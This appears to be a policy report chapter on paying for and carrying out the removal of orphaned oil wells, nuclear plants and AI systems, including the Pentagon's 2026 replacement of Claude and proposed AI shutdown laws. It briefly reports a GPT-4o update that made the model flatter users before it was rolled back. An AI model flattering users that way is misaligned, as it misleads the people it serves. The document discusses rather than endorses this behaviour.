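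EDF (2023), an environmental group, cited the study in urging Louisiana to tighten its rules, but misread one of its numbers. It told the regulator that less than 4% of inactive wells are "ever" plugged and reclaimed, when the study's figures are yearly. If owners decommission 2% of idle wells each year and restart none, a third will be decommissioned after 20 years. That is still slow, so EDF's main point holds.

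### Tests that an idle well can pass

Regulators have tried fees, time limits and activity tests. Arkansas generally refuses temporary status to a well that has not produced for ten years. North Dakota lets a blanket bond cover no more than six long-idle wells, so an operator with more must cover the rest separately.

Texas counts an inactive well as active again once it has produced at least five barrels of oil a month for three months, or one barrel a month for a year. The threshold is meant to stop owners from restarting the inactivity period by running a dead well for a day, but one barrel a month is still very little oil. Inside Climate News' *Low-Producing Oil Wells in Texas Cause Headaches for Landowners* (2025) describes wells on a ranch near San Angelo that yield a couple of barrels a month. The landowner believes they break state rules and wants them shut. The company says they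 comply, and admits that it is struggling to break even, let alone pay for plugging.

Time limits fail if owners can miss them without a meaningful penalty. Alberta's regulator could order an owner to plug a well, but it issued only 25 such orders in 2006 and 2007, and by June 2009 owners had plugged just two of the wells. In Kansas, the fine for leaving a well idle without permission was $100.

The Alberta Energy Regulator now also sets a yearly quota for how much the province's industry as a whole must spend on closing sites, adjusted for market conditions and past spending (*Industry-Wide Closure Spend Requirements for 2026*, 2025). The quota makes some work start every year without setting a date for any particular well. But a company may spend its share on the cheapest sites and leave the worst for later.

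The amounts are also small compared with the cleanup needed. Companies spent more than C$1 billion on cleanup in the latest year, yet Alberta's total oil and gas liability rose to C$38 billion (Anderson (2026), in *Alberta Energy Regulator pegs oil and gas clean-up bill at $38 billion*). At C$1 billion a year, clearing the existing liability alone would take 38 years.

### Selling the bill to a weaker company

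A sale can make both the buyer and the seller richer just by moving a cleanup bill to a company that will never pay it. Suppose a financially strong company owns 100 old wells that will earn another $2.0 million and then cost $7.1 million to remove. It sells them for $1.0 million to a company with no other assets, which collects the income and then goes bankrupt. The table shows each party's gain or loss in millions of dollars.

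| Party | Strong company keeps the wells | Strong company sells them |
|---|---|---|
| Strong company | −5.1 | +1.0 |
| Buyer | 0 | +1.0 |
| Public | 0 | −7.1 |

The sale creates no value, since the total is −$5.1 million with or without it. The companies' combined gain of $7.1 million equals the public's loss. Real sales can have better motives, such as a buyer with lower running costs, but Armitage and colleagues found that low-value wells tend to go to low-value companies, which fits this pattern. EDF estimated that Louisiana had $5.2 billion of closure costs in wells that had negative value and were likely to pass to owners unable to pay.

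A regulator can refuse to approve the sale. After the oil company Redwater Energy failed, Alberta began requiring companies involved in a licence transfer to have assets worth twice their estimated cleanup costs immediately afterwards. That rule would have blocked the sale in the example. But the assets are mostly oil and gas wells, so a buyer can pass the test when prices are high and be unable to pay for cleanup a few years later.

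Another approach is to secure the money when the site changes hands. Arkansas requires a bond for essentially the full cost when a marginal well is transferred. Under that rule, the buyer in the example would have to provide a $7.1 million bond to earn $2.0 million, so it would not buy the well. Global News' *Rancher says Alberta well cleanup fund a positive step* describes a plan under which a company would first pay up to $50,000 for a well and then make further payments over ten years. The money would stay with the well whoever owned it. If the well stopped earning in year three, however, most of the instalments would still be unpaid.

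The law can also make a site's buyer, its seller or both liable for cleanup. Under successor liability, the buyer must clean up everything it acquires, including damage done before the purchase. Under predecessor liability, a former owner must pay if the current one can't. Louisiana's 2022 climate plan proposed holding former operators accountable for orphaned wells.

Predecessor liability removes the profit from the sale above, because the strong company would have to pay the $7.1 million bill if the buyer went bankrupt. It therefore has good reason to check the buyer's finances, demand a bond or plug the wells before selling. It also knows more about the wells than the regulator does, and it can refuse the deal.

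The rule is harsher on a company that sold a well in good condition 30 years ago to a careful buyer, whose successor then neglected it. Fear of such bills could also discourage companies from selling to operators who would run the wells better. A fair version might hold each former owner responsible only for wells that already existed at the time of its sale, and release it if the buyer posted a full bond. The rule also won't help if every former owner has dissolved.

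### Redwater: who gets paid first

Bankruptcy raises a different problem, because the company's remaining money can't cover both its cleanup and its debts. The leading Canadian case began in Alberta in 2015, when Redwater, an oil and gas company, owed its main lender about C$5.1 million. Of its about 87 licensed wells, 17 were still profitable, and cleaning up the rest would have cost more than those 17 were worth.

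Grant Thornton, the firm that took charge of Redwater's assets as receiver, kept the 17 good wells, which it planned to sell to pay the lender, and disowned the rest. The provincial regulator ordered it to plug the disowned wells and refused to approve a sale until somebody had dealt with them. Grant Thornton replied that federal bankruptcy law allowed it to disown the wells and overrode the province's rules. A trial judge agreed in 2016, as did the majority of Alberta's appeal court in 2017.

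The Supreme Court of Canada reversed those decisions by five votes to two in January 2019. The majority held that bankruptcy law protected receivers and trustees from paying for the cleanup with their own money but did not release Redwater's estate, meaning its leftover money and property, according to the court staff's summary, *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton Ltd* (2019).

The court also had to decide whether the cleanup was an ordinary debt, to be ranked with other creditors' claims. Torys' *SCC says orphan wells cannot be ignored* (2019) explains that an earlier case had set three conditions for this. The company must owe the obligation to a creditor, the company must have incurred it before the bankruptcy, and it must be possible to put a monetary value on it. The majority found that Redwater's cleanup failed two of these conditions, because the regulator was enforcing a duty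 to the public and so was not a creditor, and because the cost was too remote and uncertain. The two dissenting judges thought that the cleanup orders were ordinary claims and that the provincial rules undermined the federal law.

Because the cleanup did not count as a creditor's claim, the estate had to pay for it before paying any creditor. In an invented example, a bankrupt company's good wells sell for $4 million, its other wells need $6 million of cleanup, and it owes a bank $5 million. All $4 million goes to the cleanup, and the bank gets nothing.

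| Who receives or pays, $ million | Receiver can disown the bad wells | Cleanup comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Bank receives | 4 | 0 |
| Estate pays for cleanup | 0 | 4 |
| Others must pay for cleanup | 6 | 2 |

The ruling changes who loses the $4 million but doesn't provide the missing $2 million. Torys, a law firm, objects that the ruling makes lenders pay although they did not pollute. Lenders may lend less to small producers, some of which could then fail. Receivers may also turn down cases that would leave nothing for their fees, and the province has less reason to fix its own rules.

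These costs are real, but lenders are better placed than taxpayers to prevent the problem. A bank can inspect the wells before it lends, require the borrower to plug some each year and refuse a company with too many dead wells. A surety does much the same work. Torys doubts that lenders can judge a risk that the court itself considered too uncertain to value. Neither lenders nor sureties can judge it precisely, but a rough estimate is enough to tell 17 good wells from 70 bad ones.

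The order of payment also matters little if the operator has almost nothing left. Three US coal companies that went bankrupt between 2014 and 2016 had promised to pay benefits to miners with black lung disease. Their bankruptcies left a federal trust fund responsible for an estimated $865 million of those benefits, according to GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2020). The companies had posted $27.4 million in collateral, about 3% of that amount. These were medical and income benefits, so the fund could not reduce the bill by waiting.

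### Alberta's orphans

In Alberta, the Orphan Well Association, a non-profit set up in 2002 to clean up after failed companies, would have to cover the missing $2 million. The industry funds it through a yearly levy, though it has also had government grants and interest-free loans. Its estimate for 2026 was a record C$1.66 billion, nearly 50% higher than the year before, Riley reports.

Most of the increase came from one company. Long Run Exploration entered receivership in March 2025, and on 7 April 2026 the receiver confirmed that it no longer controlled the sites, according to the Alberta Energy Regulator's *AER Designates Long Run Exploration Ltd.'s Sites to Orphan Well Association* (2026). The association took on 383 facilities and 2,121 sections of pipeline along with the 4,031 wells. The Narwhal found that a sworn statement early in the receivership had put the liability at about C$477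 million. The association now expects to spend C$500 million.

The regulator says it is collecting C$154 million through the levy this fiscal year, according to CTV News' *Alberta's abandoned oil and gas wells have skyrocketed in number*. At that rate, paying for the current work would take almost 11 years, even if no other company failed. Landowners have gone to court over what they consider chronic underfunding by the regulator (Global News' *Alberta landowners challenge ‘chronic underfunding’ for orphan well cleanup*).

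The association wrote that struggling companies are on its "radar for a long time" before it receives their wells. The bill was therefore foreseeable, and a regulator could act while the company still has income. It could require the company to spend a fixed share of its revenue on plugging, or stop it from paying dividends. Under Redwater, cleanup comes first when a failed company's remaining assets are divided, and acting early could mean that more is left.

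Like West Virginia's pool, the levy is unfair to careful operators. But the companies that pay it have a reason to lobby for stricter checks on weak competitors, which taxpayers scattered across a province rarely do.

### Taxpayers as the last resort

The British government has agreed that taxpayers will cover any final shortfall in the decommissioning fund for Sizewell C, a nuclear power station under construction in eastern England. The plant should be fully operational in 2039 and run for at least 60 years, so any shortfall would appear after 2099.

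The Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026) calls the whole arrangement a "terrible deal". Private investors can expect to earn more than 10% a year while consumers and taxpayers carry much of the risk. If construction costs reach £47.7 billion, the top of the government's range, consumers could pay £9.8 billion more during construction and another £12 billion while the plant runs. The investors would put in an extra £30 million. The committee doubts that this gives them enough reason to control costs.

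The government says it could not have negotiated better terms in the current market. There is also a more general case for the decommissioning promise. Few companies can credibly guarantee a payment due in the next century, and investors would charge a lot to take on an open-ended risk that far in the future. The state will probably still exist then. It would also have to make an abandoned reactor safe even without a promise, so taxpayers would have carried the risk even if the government had refused to sign.

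That argument justifies making the state the last to pay, but not providing the guarantee for free. A government that accepts such a risk can charge a yearly fee for it, have the cost estimated independently every few years, and make the owner increase its payments while the plant is earning. If the fund looks £1 billion short in year 20 of the plant's 60-year life, the owner can fill the gap from the remaining 40 years of income, which it couldn't do if the shortfall appeared in year 60.

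### When an AI developer retires, sells or fails

When a developer withdraws an AI model, its customers do most of the removal work, but the developer controls how much time they get, so a rule has to impose duties on both.

If a solvent developer retires a model, it should keep the old version running, unchanged, until its customers have had a reasonable time to move. The developer will want a short overlap because old models occupy chips it could use more profitably, and a slow customer should not be able to keep a model running forever. The original contract should therefore set the notice period, while the customer can still choose another supplier.

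When a developer sells a product, the buyer should agree in writing to keep every existing promise to customers. The seller should stay liable for a limited period in case the buyer turns out to be a shell company or closes the product after a month. Two years would be long enough to discourage a sale meant only to shed obligations, without making the seller responsible for decisions a later owner makes a decade after the sale.

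A developer's insolvency is the hardest case, because a receiver will want to sell the profitable parts of the business and drop the rest, as Grant Thornton did in Redwater. That ruling would probably not help the customers. A developer's promise to assist them is a contractual obligation to particular companies, so it looks much more like an ordinary debt than a duty to the public. In Canada, a licence condition that a regulator enforced for the public's benefit would have a stronger claim to be met before creditors are paid, but other countries' bankruptcy laws may treat it differently.

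A deployer should therefore arrange for help that does not depend on the developer staying in business. An independent host could hold a copy of the model and enough money to run it for a while. Developers may object that each extra copy of a valuable model increases the risk of theft. Using a cloud host that already runs the model would avoid the extra copy, provided the contract lets the host continue after the developer fails.

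The money needed to buy time can be much smaller than the removal cost. Suppose the benefits agency needs three months to buy a replacement and five to install and test it. With a 25% margin, it needs ten months:

(3 + 5) × 1.25 = 10

If running the model costs $40,000 a month, a locked fund of $400,000 would cover that period. This is about 8% of the agency's $5.06 million removal cost in year 5. The agency would still have to pay for the removal, but it could do so without interrupting anyone's benefits.

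### Triggers and deadlines for a contract or rule

A trigger works best if an outsider can check whether it has been met. "When the system is no longer needed" can be disputed in the same way as a well's "future utility", a term that Louisiana's rules left undefined. The periods below are proposals for deployers that don't have their own drill results to use instead.

| Trigger | Who acts | What must happen, and by when |
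|---|---|---|
| Developer decides to retire a model | Developer | Gives 12 months' notice and keeps the version unchanged until then |
| Customer receives that notice | Deployer | Names a replacement within 90 days and reports progress every quarter |
| Developer agrees to sell the product | Seller and buyer | Buyer accepts all duties before the sale closes; seller stays liable for two years |
| Developer has less than 12 months' cash, or misses a payment to its host | Developer | Tells customers and fills the locked fund within 30 days |
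| Developer enters bankruptcy | Independent host | Takes over immediately and runs the model for the funded period |
| Model has handled under 5% of its usual work for six months | Deployer | Submits a removal plan within 90 days and finishes within a year, or proves a real need |

The cash trigger matters most because it takes effect while the developer can still pay. But if customers read the notice and leave at once, it could cause the failure it is meant to prepare for. A confidential warning to a regulator would reduce that risk but give customers less time. For a public service, the earlier warning to customers is probably worth the risk.

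The 5% test is for systems that an organisation has replaced but never disconnected. It compares a model's current workload with its past workload, because a fixed minimum would be as easy to meet as a one-barrel-a-month minimum for an oil well. A fallback model would fail the test even if it were useful, so the deployer can keep one by showing that it still passes its drills.

### Where a fixed date does harm

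A single deadline can create more work than the available crews and regulators can handle. Texas had about 160,000 idle wells when a bill proposed limiting idle time to 15 years. *Bipartisan bill to cap unplugged Texas oil wells* reports that amendments would have given owners until 2040 if they filed a plugging plan, partly because the state needed time to find enough rigs and crews. The regulator would also have needed 54 new employees in the first year and 86 by the third, according to *Texas bill sets 15 year limit for inactive oil and gas wells*.

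The same could happen if a government banned a widely used model. Suppose 400 deployers have six months to replace it, and the specialist firms they rely on can complete 40 replacements a month. Only 240 deployers will have finished by the deadline, leaving 160 without a replacement. Staggered dates would let the regulator require the most harmful uses to be replaced first, and would keep deployers from bidding up the price of the same engineers.

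A fixed removal date is most dangerous where people depend on the service every day. If the benefits agency's replacement wrongly refuses one claim in ten during testing, switching on schedule would hurt more people than waiting two months. The Pentagon, which has more money and engineers than a benefits office, overran its own six-month limit for replacing Claude.

Rules can deal with this by setting one deadline for stopping a harmful use and another for finishing the removal. If a model is refusing valid claims, the agency should stop acting on its refusals within days and have caseworkers review them, even if replacing the software takes a year. The rules should allow no extension of the first deadline.

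Extensions to the second should be available for a fee. The deployer would have to show that a test had failed or a supplier was late, and someone else would decide whether to grant the extension. Each fee could be higher than the last and set above what the deployer saves by waiting. An organisation that values next year's dollar at 90 cents saves about $506,000 by postponing a $5.06 million removal for a year, or about $42,000 a month. A fee of $5,000 a month would be too low to discourage delay, like the $500 charge on an $87,000 well.

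## Carrying out a removal of AI or network equipment

In 2026 the Pentagon had to remove Anthropic's model Claude from military systems by a fixed date, while staff were using it in a war. The order followed a dispute over the terms of use. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

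On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with it, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The military had six months to phase Claude out.

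### What Claude was doing

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In early March 2026, Anthropic's AI models were the only ones running on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Claude was used mainly to search and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports.

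Installing a different model was the easy part of replacing Claude at the Pentagon. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn said that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an independent agent, and had no control over weapons. But technicians had to disconnect it from each program separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

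Users also did not want to lose what they had built with Claude. The military uses Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, for intelligence analysis and targeting. Maven relied on prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Anthropic's coding tool. A source told Reuters, in a story carried by Air Force Times, that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Pentagon developers also expected to lose the agents they had made to sift data.

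### The deadline moved twice

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, turned Hegseth's announcement into formal orders in two memos. Each gave the department 180 days from its own date, so the second memo postponed the deadline. Breaking Defense, which obtained the second memo, reports the dates in *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

| Order | Issued | Deadline |
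|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement | 27 February | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo | 6 March | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo | 2 April | 29 September |
| Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to contractors | 9 July | 1 September |

The laboratory chose an earlier date than the rest of the department to leave time for paperwork and contract changes. It asked contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August, about three weeks after the notice, though some had heard earlier. That left little time to find every purchased application that relies on Claude.

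It was also unclear how much contractors had to remove. The government's lawyers told a court that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude for other customers, or even to write software for a military system under a general licence. The Pentagon could still forbid the military use by a separate instruction, according to the legal summary *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. However, the laboratory asked contractors in its notice to remove "all products and services provided by Anthropic". A cautious contractor would probably have removed more than the designation required.

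### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic's challenges went to two federal courts, and it won in one and lost in the other. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), a federal court in California heard the challenge under a defence law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, and the federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge under a procurement law, 41 U.S.C. 4713.

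The California court suspended the first designation on 26 March. On 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend the second, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 27 August, the day of Hegseth's original deadline, the California judge ruled for Anthropic on most of the case. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the second designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering asking the full appeals court to review that decision.

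The judges also disagreed about the danger. The California judge found that Anthropic had no access to its models once they were running in a national security system, and that the government had punished it for criticism. The majority in Washington rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions could shut down during an operation.

Neither ruling required the Pentagon to keep Claude. The California judge wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, so the removal could go ahead even if Anthropic won in every court. But such a win might have let contractors use Claude again, which gave them a reason to delay removing it.

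### What caused the delay

The lawsuit probably pushed the deadline back by 27 days. Davies issued the second memo a week after the California court's suspension, and it was nearly identical to the first except that it no longer called Anthropic an "unacceptable supply chain risk". The timing suggests that the suspension prompted the rewrite, although Breaking Defense gives no reason for the new date.

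Some of the delay was clearly technical. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the security contractor RunSafe, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

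The Pentagon moved nearly all its classified work in about seven months, so either Saunders's estimate was too high or officials hurried the approvals. A hospital or benefits office that needs outside approval can't count on moving that fast.

Passing the order down also took time. The Air Force issued its own instruction, less than a page long, on 21 May. That was 83 days after Hegseth's announcement, or nearly half of the original six months.

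Staff also held back, some because they expected a settlement. The chief information officer of one federal agency told Reuters of a plan to move slowly, betting on an agreement before the deadline. That bet had some basis, since the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic right after announcing the ban and wrote "we are very close here", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

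Others preferred Claude. One contractor told Reuters that xAI's model Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The contractor also said that career IT staff hated the order because they had finally got military users comfortable with AI. An official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

Nobody has published how many days of delay this resistance caused. The accounts are anonymous, and the motives in one are mixed, since it describes staff who were slow to replace Claude because they were still building workflows with it.

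Maven is the best evidence that technical difficulty did not determine when the removal finished. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If he was right, one of the most heavily customised systems was among the first to finish moving. Palantir had contracts potentially worth more than $1 billion to protect, and the military was using Maven in a war, so both had strong reasons to hurry.

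### Finished by 11 October, at an unknown cost

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. The replacements came from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with models whose weights anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar did not give a completion date, but by his account the removal ended no more than 45 days after the first deadline and 12 days after the last one. His statement was about the Pentagon, so some contractors may not have finished.

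The claim of "no operational impact" is hard to accept without evidence, partly because Sankar's company sells the ability to switch models. According to the Reuters story, some staff had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel earlier in the year, which is an impact even if no operation failed. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok far faster. That could well be true, but it compares new models with an older one, and Michael did not cite a test.

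Vincent also quotes an official who pays for Claude at home and says they can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. The portal offered only Google's Gemini until it added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Because the portal never offered Claude, the complaint is about how the Pentagon sets up AI and can't be used to measure what users lost in the removal.

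The Pentagon does not appear to have published a total cost for the removal. Saunders called it "substantial" without giving a figure. Anthropic's contract of July 2025, worth up to $200 million, was for supplying AI, and Anthropic's claim to have lost billions of dollars in business concerns its own sales, so neither figure measures the cost of removal. An estimate would need to include Palantir's rebuilding costs, the cost of each recertification, and the hours that staff lost while they worked by hand.

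Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, because that model might also have fallen behind its competitors. This lesson applies whichever side was right in the dispute.

### The GPT-4o reversals

OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o in ChatGPT needed no security approval or new equipment, but one of them still failed. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made the model flatter users. The rollback took about a day, and users had little reason to object because they got back a version they already knew.

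By contrast, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu at the same time, with no period in which users could try both. Many protested, some because they had adapted how they worked to the old model and others because they had come to treat it as a companion. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did so despite new protests. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the remaining attachment to GPT-4o, because users on the free plan could not choose it. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people.

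The six months of overlap probably did more than the two weeks' notice to make the second attempt succeed, since most people had moved by then. But the overlap also gave the most attached users another six months to rely on the model. A developer that offers an overlap should announce the end date at the start.

An inventory of software connections would not have shown this kind of dependence. A company can look for it by asking users what they would miss, or by hiding the old model from a small random group for a week and counting how many ask for it back.

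### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

The US programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from telephone networks had too little money. Congress ordered the removal on security grounds and in December 2020 provided $1.9 billion to reimburse smaller carriers, many of them rural. By early 2022 carriers had asked for about $5.6 billion. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, checked the applications and accepted about $4.98 billion of costs.

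The FCC divided the available money among eligible carriers, covering about 39.5% of each one's approved costs. A carrier with $10 million in approved costs could claim $3.95 million and had to find the rest or wait. Some carriers told the FCC that they could not finish without more money. Congress authorised another $3.08 billion in December 2024, four years after the first appropriation, when many carriers were still using Chinese equipment.

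The top-up equalled the gap that the FCC had calculated in 2022:

4.98 − 1.90 = 3.08

It therefore included nothing for any rise in prices over the two and a half years in between. The first appropriation was too small because it was in line with carriers' estimates, which proved far too low. The FCC had published those estimates, which totaled about $1.8 billion, in September 2020.

Replacing a telephone network means sending crews to towers, often in places with short building seasons, while keeping the old network running so that people can still call an ambulance. Replacing an AI model requires no tower work, but the Pentagon started with even less information than Congress had about the telephone networks. Hegseth set the deadline before contractors had reported where they used Claude, so nobody could have known what the removal would cost.

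### Stopping in seconds

The 35-second halt that OpenAI described in November 2026 only has to stop a model. Researchers can wait if their run halts, but an intelligence office keeps receiving reports after it loses its model.

Even an organisation that depends on its AI benefits from being able to stop it quickly, because some faults can't wait for a replacement. In those cases, staff have to change the usual removal sequence by cutting access first, moving to the fallback procedure the same day, and doing everything else afterwards. They can do this only if the fallback already exists.

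### An order of work

In a planned removal, the deployer can keep the old system running until its replacement has been shown to work. The steps in the table are for a deployer that already has a removal inventory. Each step has a warning sign that somebody outside the project can check.

| Step | What to do | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze new uses | Block new connections and workflows, and let one named person grant exceptions | The number of workflows keeps rising |
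| Export data | Copy records, prompts, workflows and logs into formats that open without the old system | Staff cannot open a random sample unaided |
| Run the replacement in parallel | Give both systems the same cases, but act on the output of only one | Unexplained disagreements pile up |
| Retrain | Teach staff the replacement's typical errors, and the manual method where they need it | Staff go back to the old tool or to private spreadsheets |
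| Cut access | Disconnect the old system for an hour, then a day, then for good | Something missing from the inventory stops working |
| Verify | Have an outsider test the work against the agreed end state | The work passes only with overtime or the project team's help |
| Reopen past decisions | Review the decisions that the old system may have got wrong | Nobody can tell which decisions it influenced |

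The freeze comes first because every new workflow adds work to all the later steps. The imaginary benefits agency connects its model to ten more programs a year. If it spends seven months removing the model in year 5 without a freeze, it will add about six connections that cost about $61,000 each to replace, or roughly $350,000 in total. Exceptions should be rare. The Pentagon meant to keep them rare by letting only Davies grant them, and only for critical work that had no alternative and included a plan to limit the risk.

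Operators should export their data while the supplier is still willing to help. Anthropic's chief executive repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude, but a bankrupt supplier may have no staff left to help.

An export also preserves the option of going back. Some contractors wanted to remove Claude so that they could restore it quickly if the Pentagon changed its mind. This is sensible if archiving costs little compared with rebuilding. If storing the old workflows costs $50,000 and rebuilding them would cost $500,000, the archive is worth the money when the chance of returning is above 10%. Archiving does not require delaying the removal, and staff who go slowly in the hope of a settlement keep adding to what they will have to move.

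The length of the parallel run depends on how rare a mistake the deployer wants to catch. If the replacement wrongly refuses one claim in 500, the chance of seeing at least one such refusal in n claims is:

1 − (499/500)ⁿ

This reaches 95% at about 1,500 claims. An office that receives 500 claims a day would get there in three days, but it would need more than a year to have the same chance of finding a mistake that affects one claim in 50,000. The test should therefore include rare cases from old files. It should also include some old cases with known answers, because comparing the two models won't reveal a mistake they both make. Running the old model for two extra months at $40,000 a month would cost the agency $80,000, a small amount compared with its $5.06 million removal cost.

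Retraining has to cover how the new model fails as well as how to operate it. Kahn worried that people at the Pentagon would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The disagreements from the parallel run make good training material. Studies of deskilling have had conflicting results, so the agency should test whether staff can do the work by hand.

The short disconnections are a low-risk way to find what the inventory missed. If the agency turns the old model off for an hour on a quiet morning and a forgotten program stops sending letters, staff can reconnect the model and fix the problem. Discovering it after the contract has ended would be much worse. An hour-long disconnection won't reveal a job that runs once a month, so the last temporary disconnection should include the end of a month.

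The person who verifies a removal should not benefit from declaring it finished. At the Pentagon, the public assurances came from the official who had negotiated with Anthropic and from a company that sells the platform. An outside tester could have given the old and new systems the same past intelligence questions and published at least the difference in error rates.

Reopening past decisions comes last because it takes longest, but preparing for it starts with the export. A US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, during a war in which the military was using Claude, and it is not publicly known whether the model's output played any part. Investigators can only answer that question if somebody kept the prompts, the outputs and the model version. A ban that requires the removal of "all products" should therefore explicitly exempt these records.

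## Writing an assurance requirement for AI

The Pentagon set a deadline for removing Claude before it knew everywhere its contractors used it. It could survive that mistake because it had a huge budget and several AI companies competing for the work. A small contractor that runs a benefits office with AI has neither. A regulator may want such a contractor to plan its exit, and secure the money for it, while it still has an income. Few laws require this yet, but some contain useful provisions.

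### What existing laws require

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must tell deployers (consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 20*). The article doesn't require anyone to test whether deployers could work without the system, or to pay for the change. These duties will take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the law.

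Another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), comes much closer to requiring a real exit. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm that uses an outside technology supplier to support a critical or important function must have a plan for leaving that supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or giving customers a worse service. The firm must identify alternatives, work out how to move the service and its data, and test and periodically review the plan. Its contract must also oblige the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period.

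A bank that buys an AI model as an online service for a critical function would normally have to meet these rules, but they leave three gaps. The bank doesn't have to lock away money for the exit. The law requires "sufficient" testing, which one bank might take to mean running a day's work on the replacement and another might take to mean a meeting about the plan. And the exit duty covers only outside suppliers, so it doesn't apply to a model the bank built itself, however hard it would be to remove.

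California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for developers of the most capable AI models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, summarises them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These duties may reveal that a model is dangerous, but they don't prepare a hospital that relies on it to operate without it.

### Bills that would make it easier to stop a model

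Several proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, but none had become law. Three members of the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. States could set stricter rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

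Two rival bills would also let the government block dangerous models, but would leave the testing to independent organisations. A separate bipartisan bill would require AI companies to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's milder Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release, but no power to block the release (King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026)).

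| Law or proposal | Status | Main duty or power | Tested exit for users | Money for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | Applies from December 2027 | Provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls | No | No |
| DORA | In force | Financial firms can leave critical suppliers | Yes | No |
| Three state laws | Enacted | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reports | None described | None described |
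| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Safety standards, blocking power, liability | None described | None described |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release | None described | None described |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | Blocking power, no binding federal standards | None described | None described |
| Kill-switch bill | Bill | Shutdown on government order | None described | None described |

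"None described" means that the published summaries mention no such duty, which is weaker evidence than the full text of a statute would be. The summaries are about protecting the public from a model, so the drafters may well have given little thought to the organisations that rely on it.

Emergency powers make exit plans more urgent. Under the SAFE AI Act, the power to halt a model would start almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. If the government halted the imaginary benefits agency's model and the agency couldn't switch to manual work in time, claimants would be paid late even though everyone had obeyed the law. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedures these proposals assume. The same question applies to the deployers whose models would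 be halted.

### Insurance pays for harm, not removal

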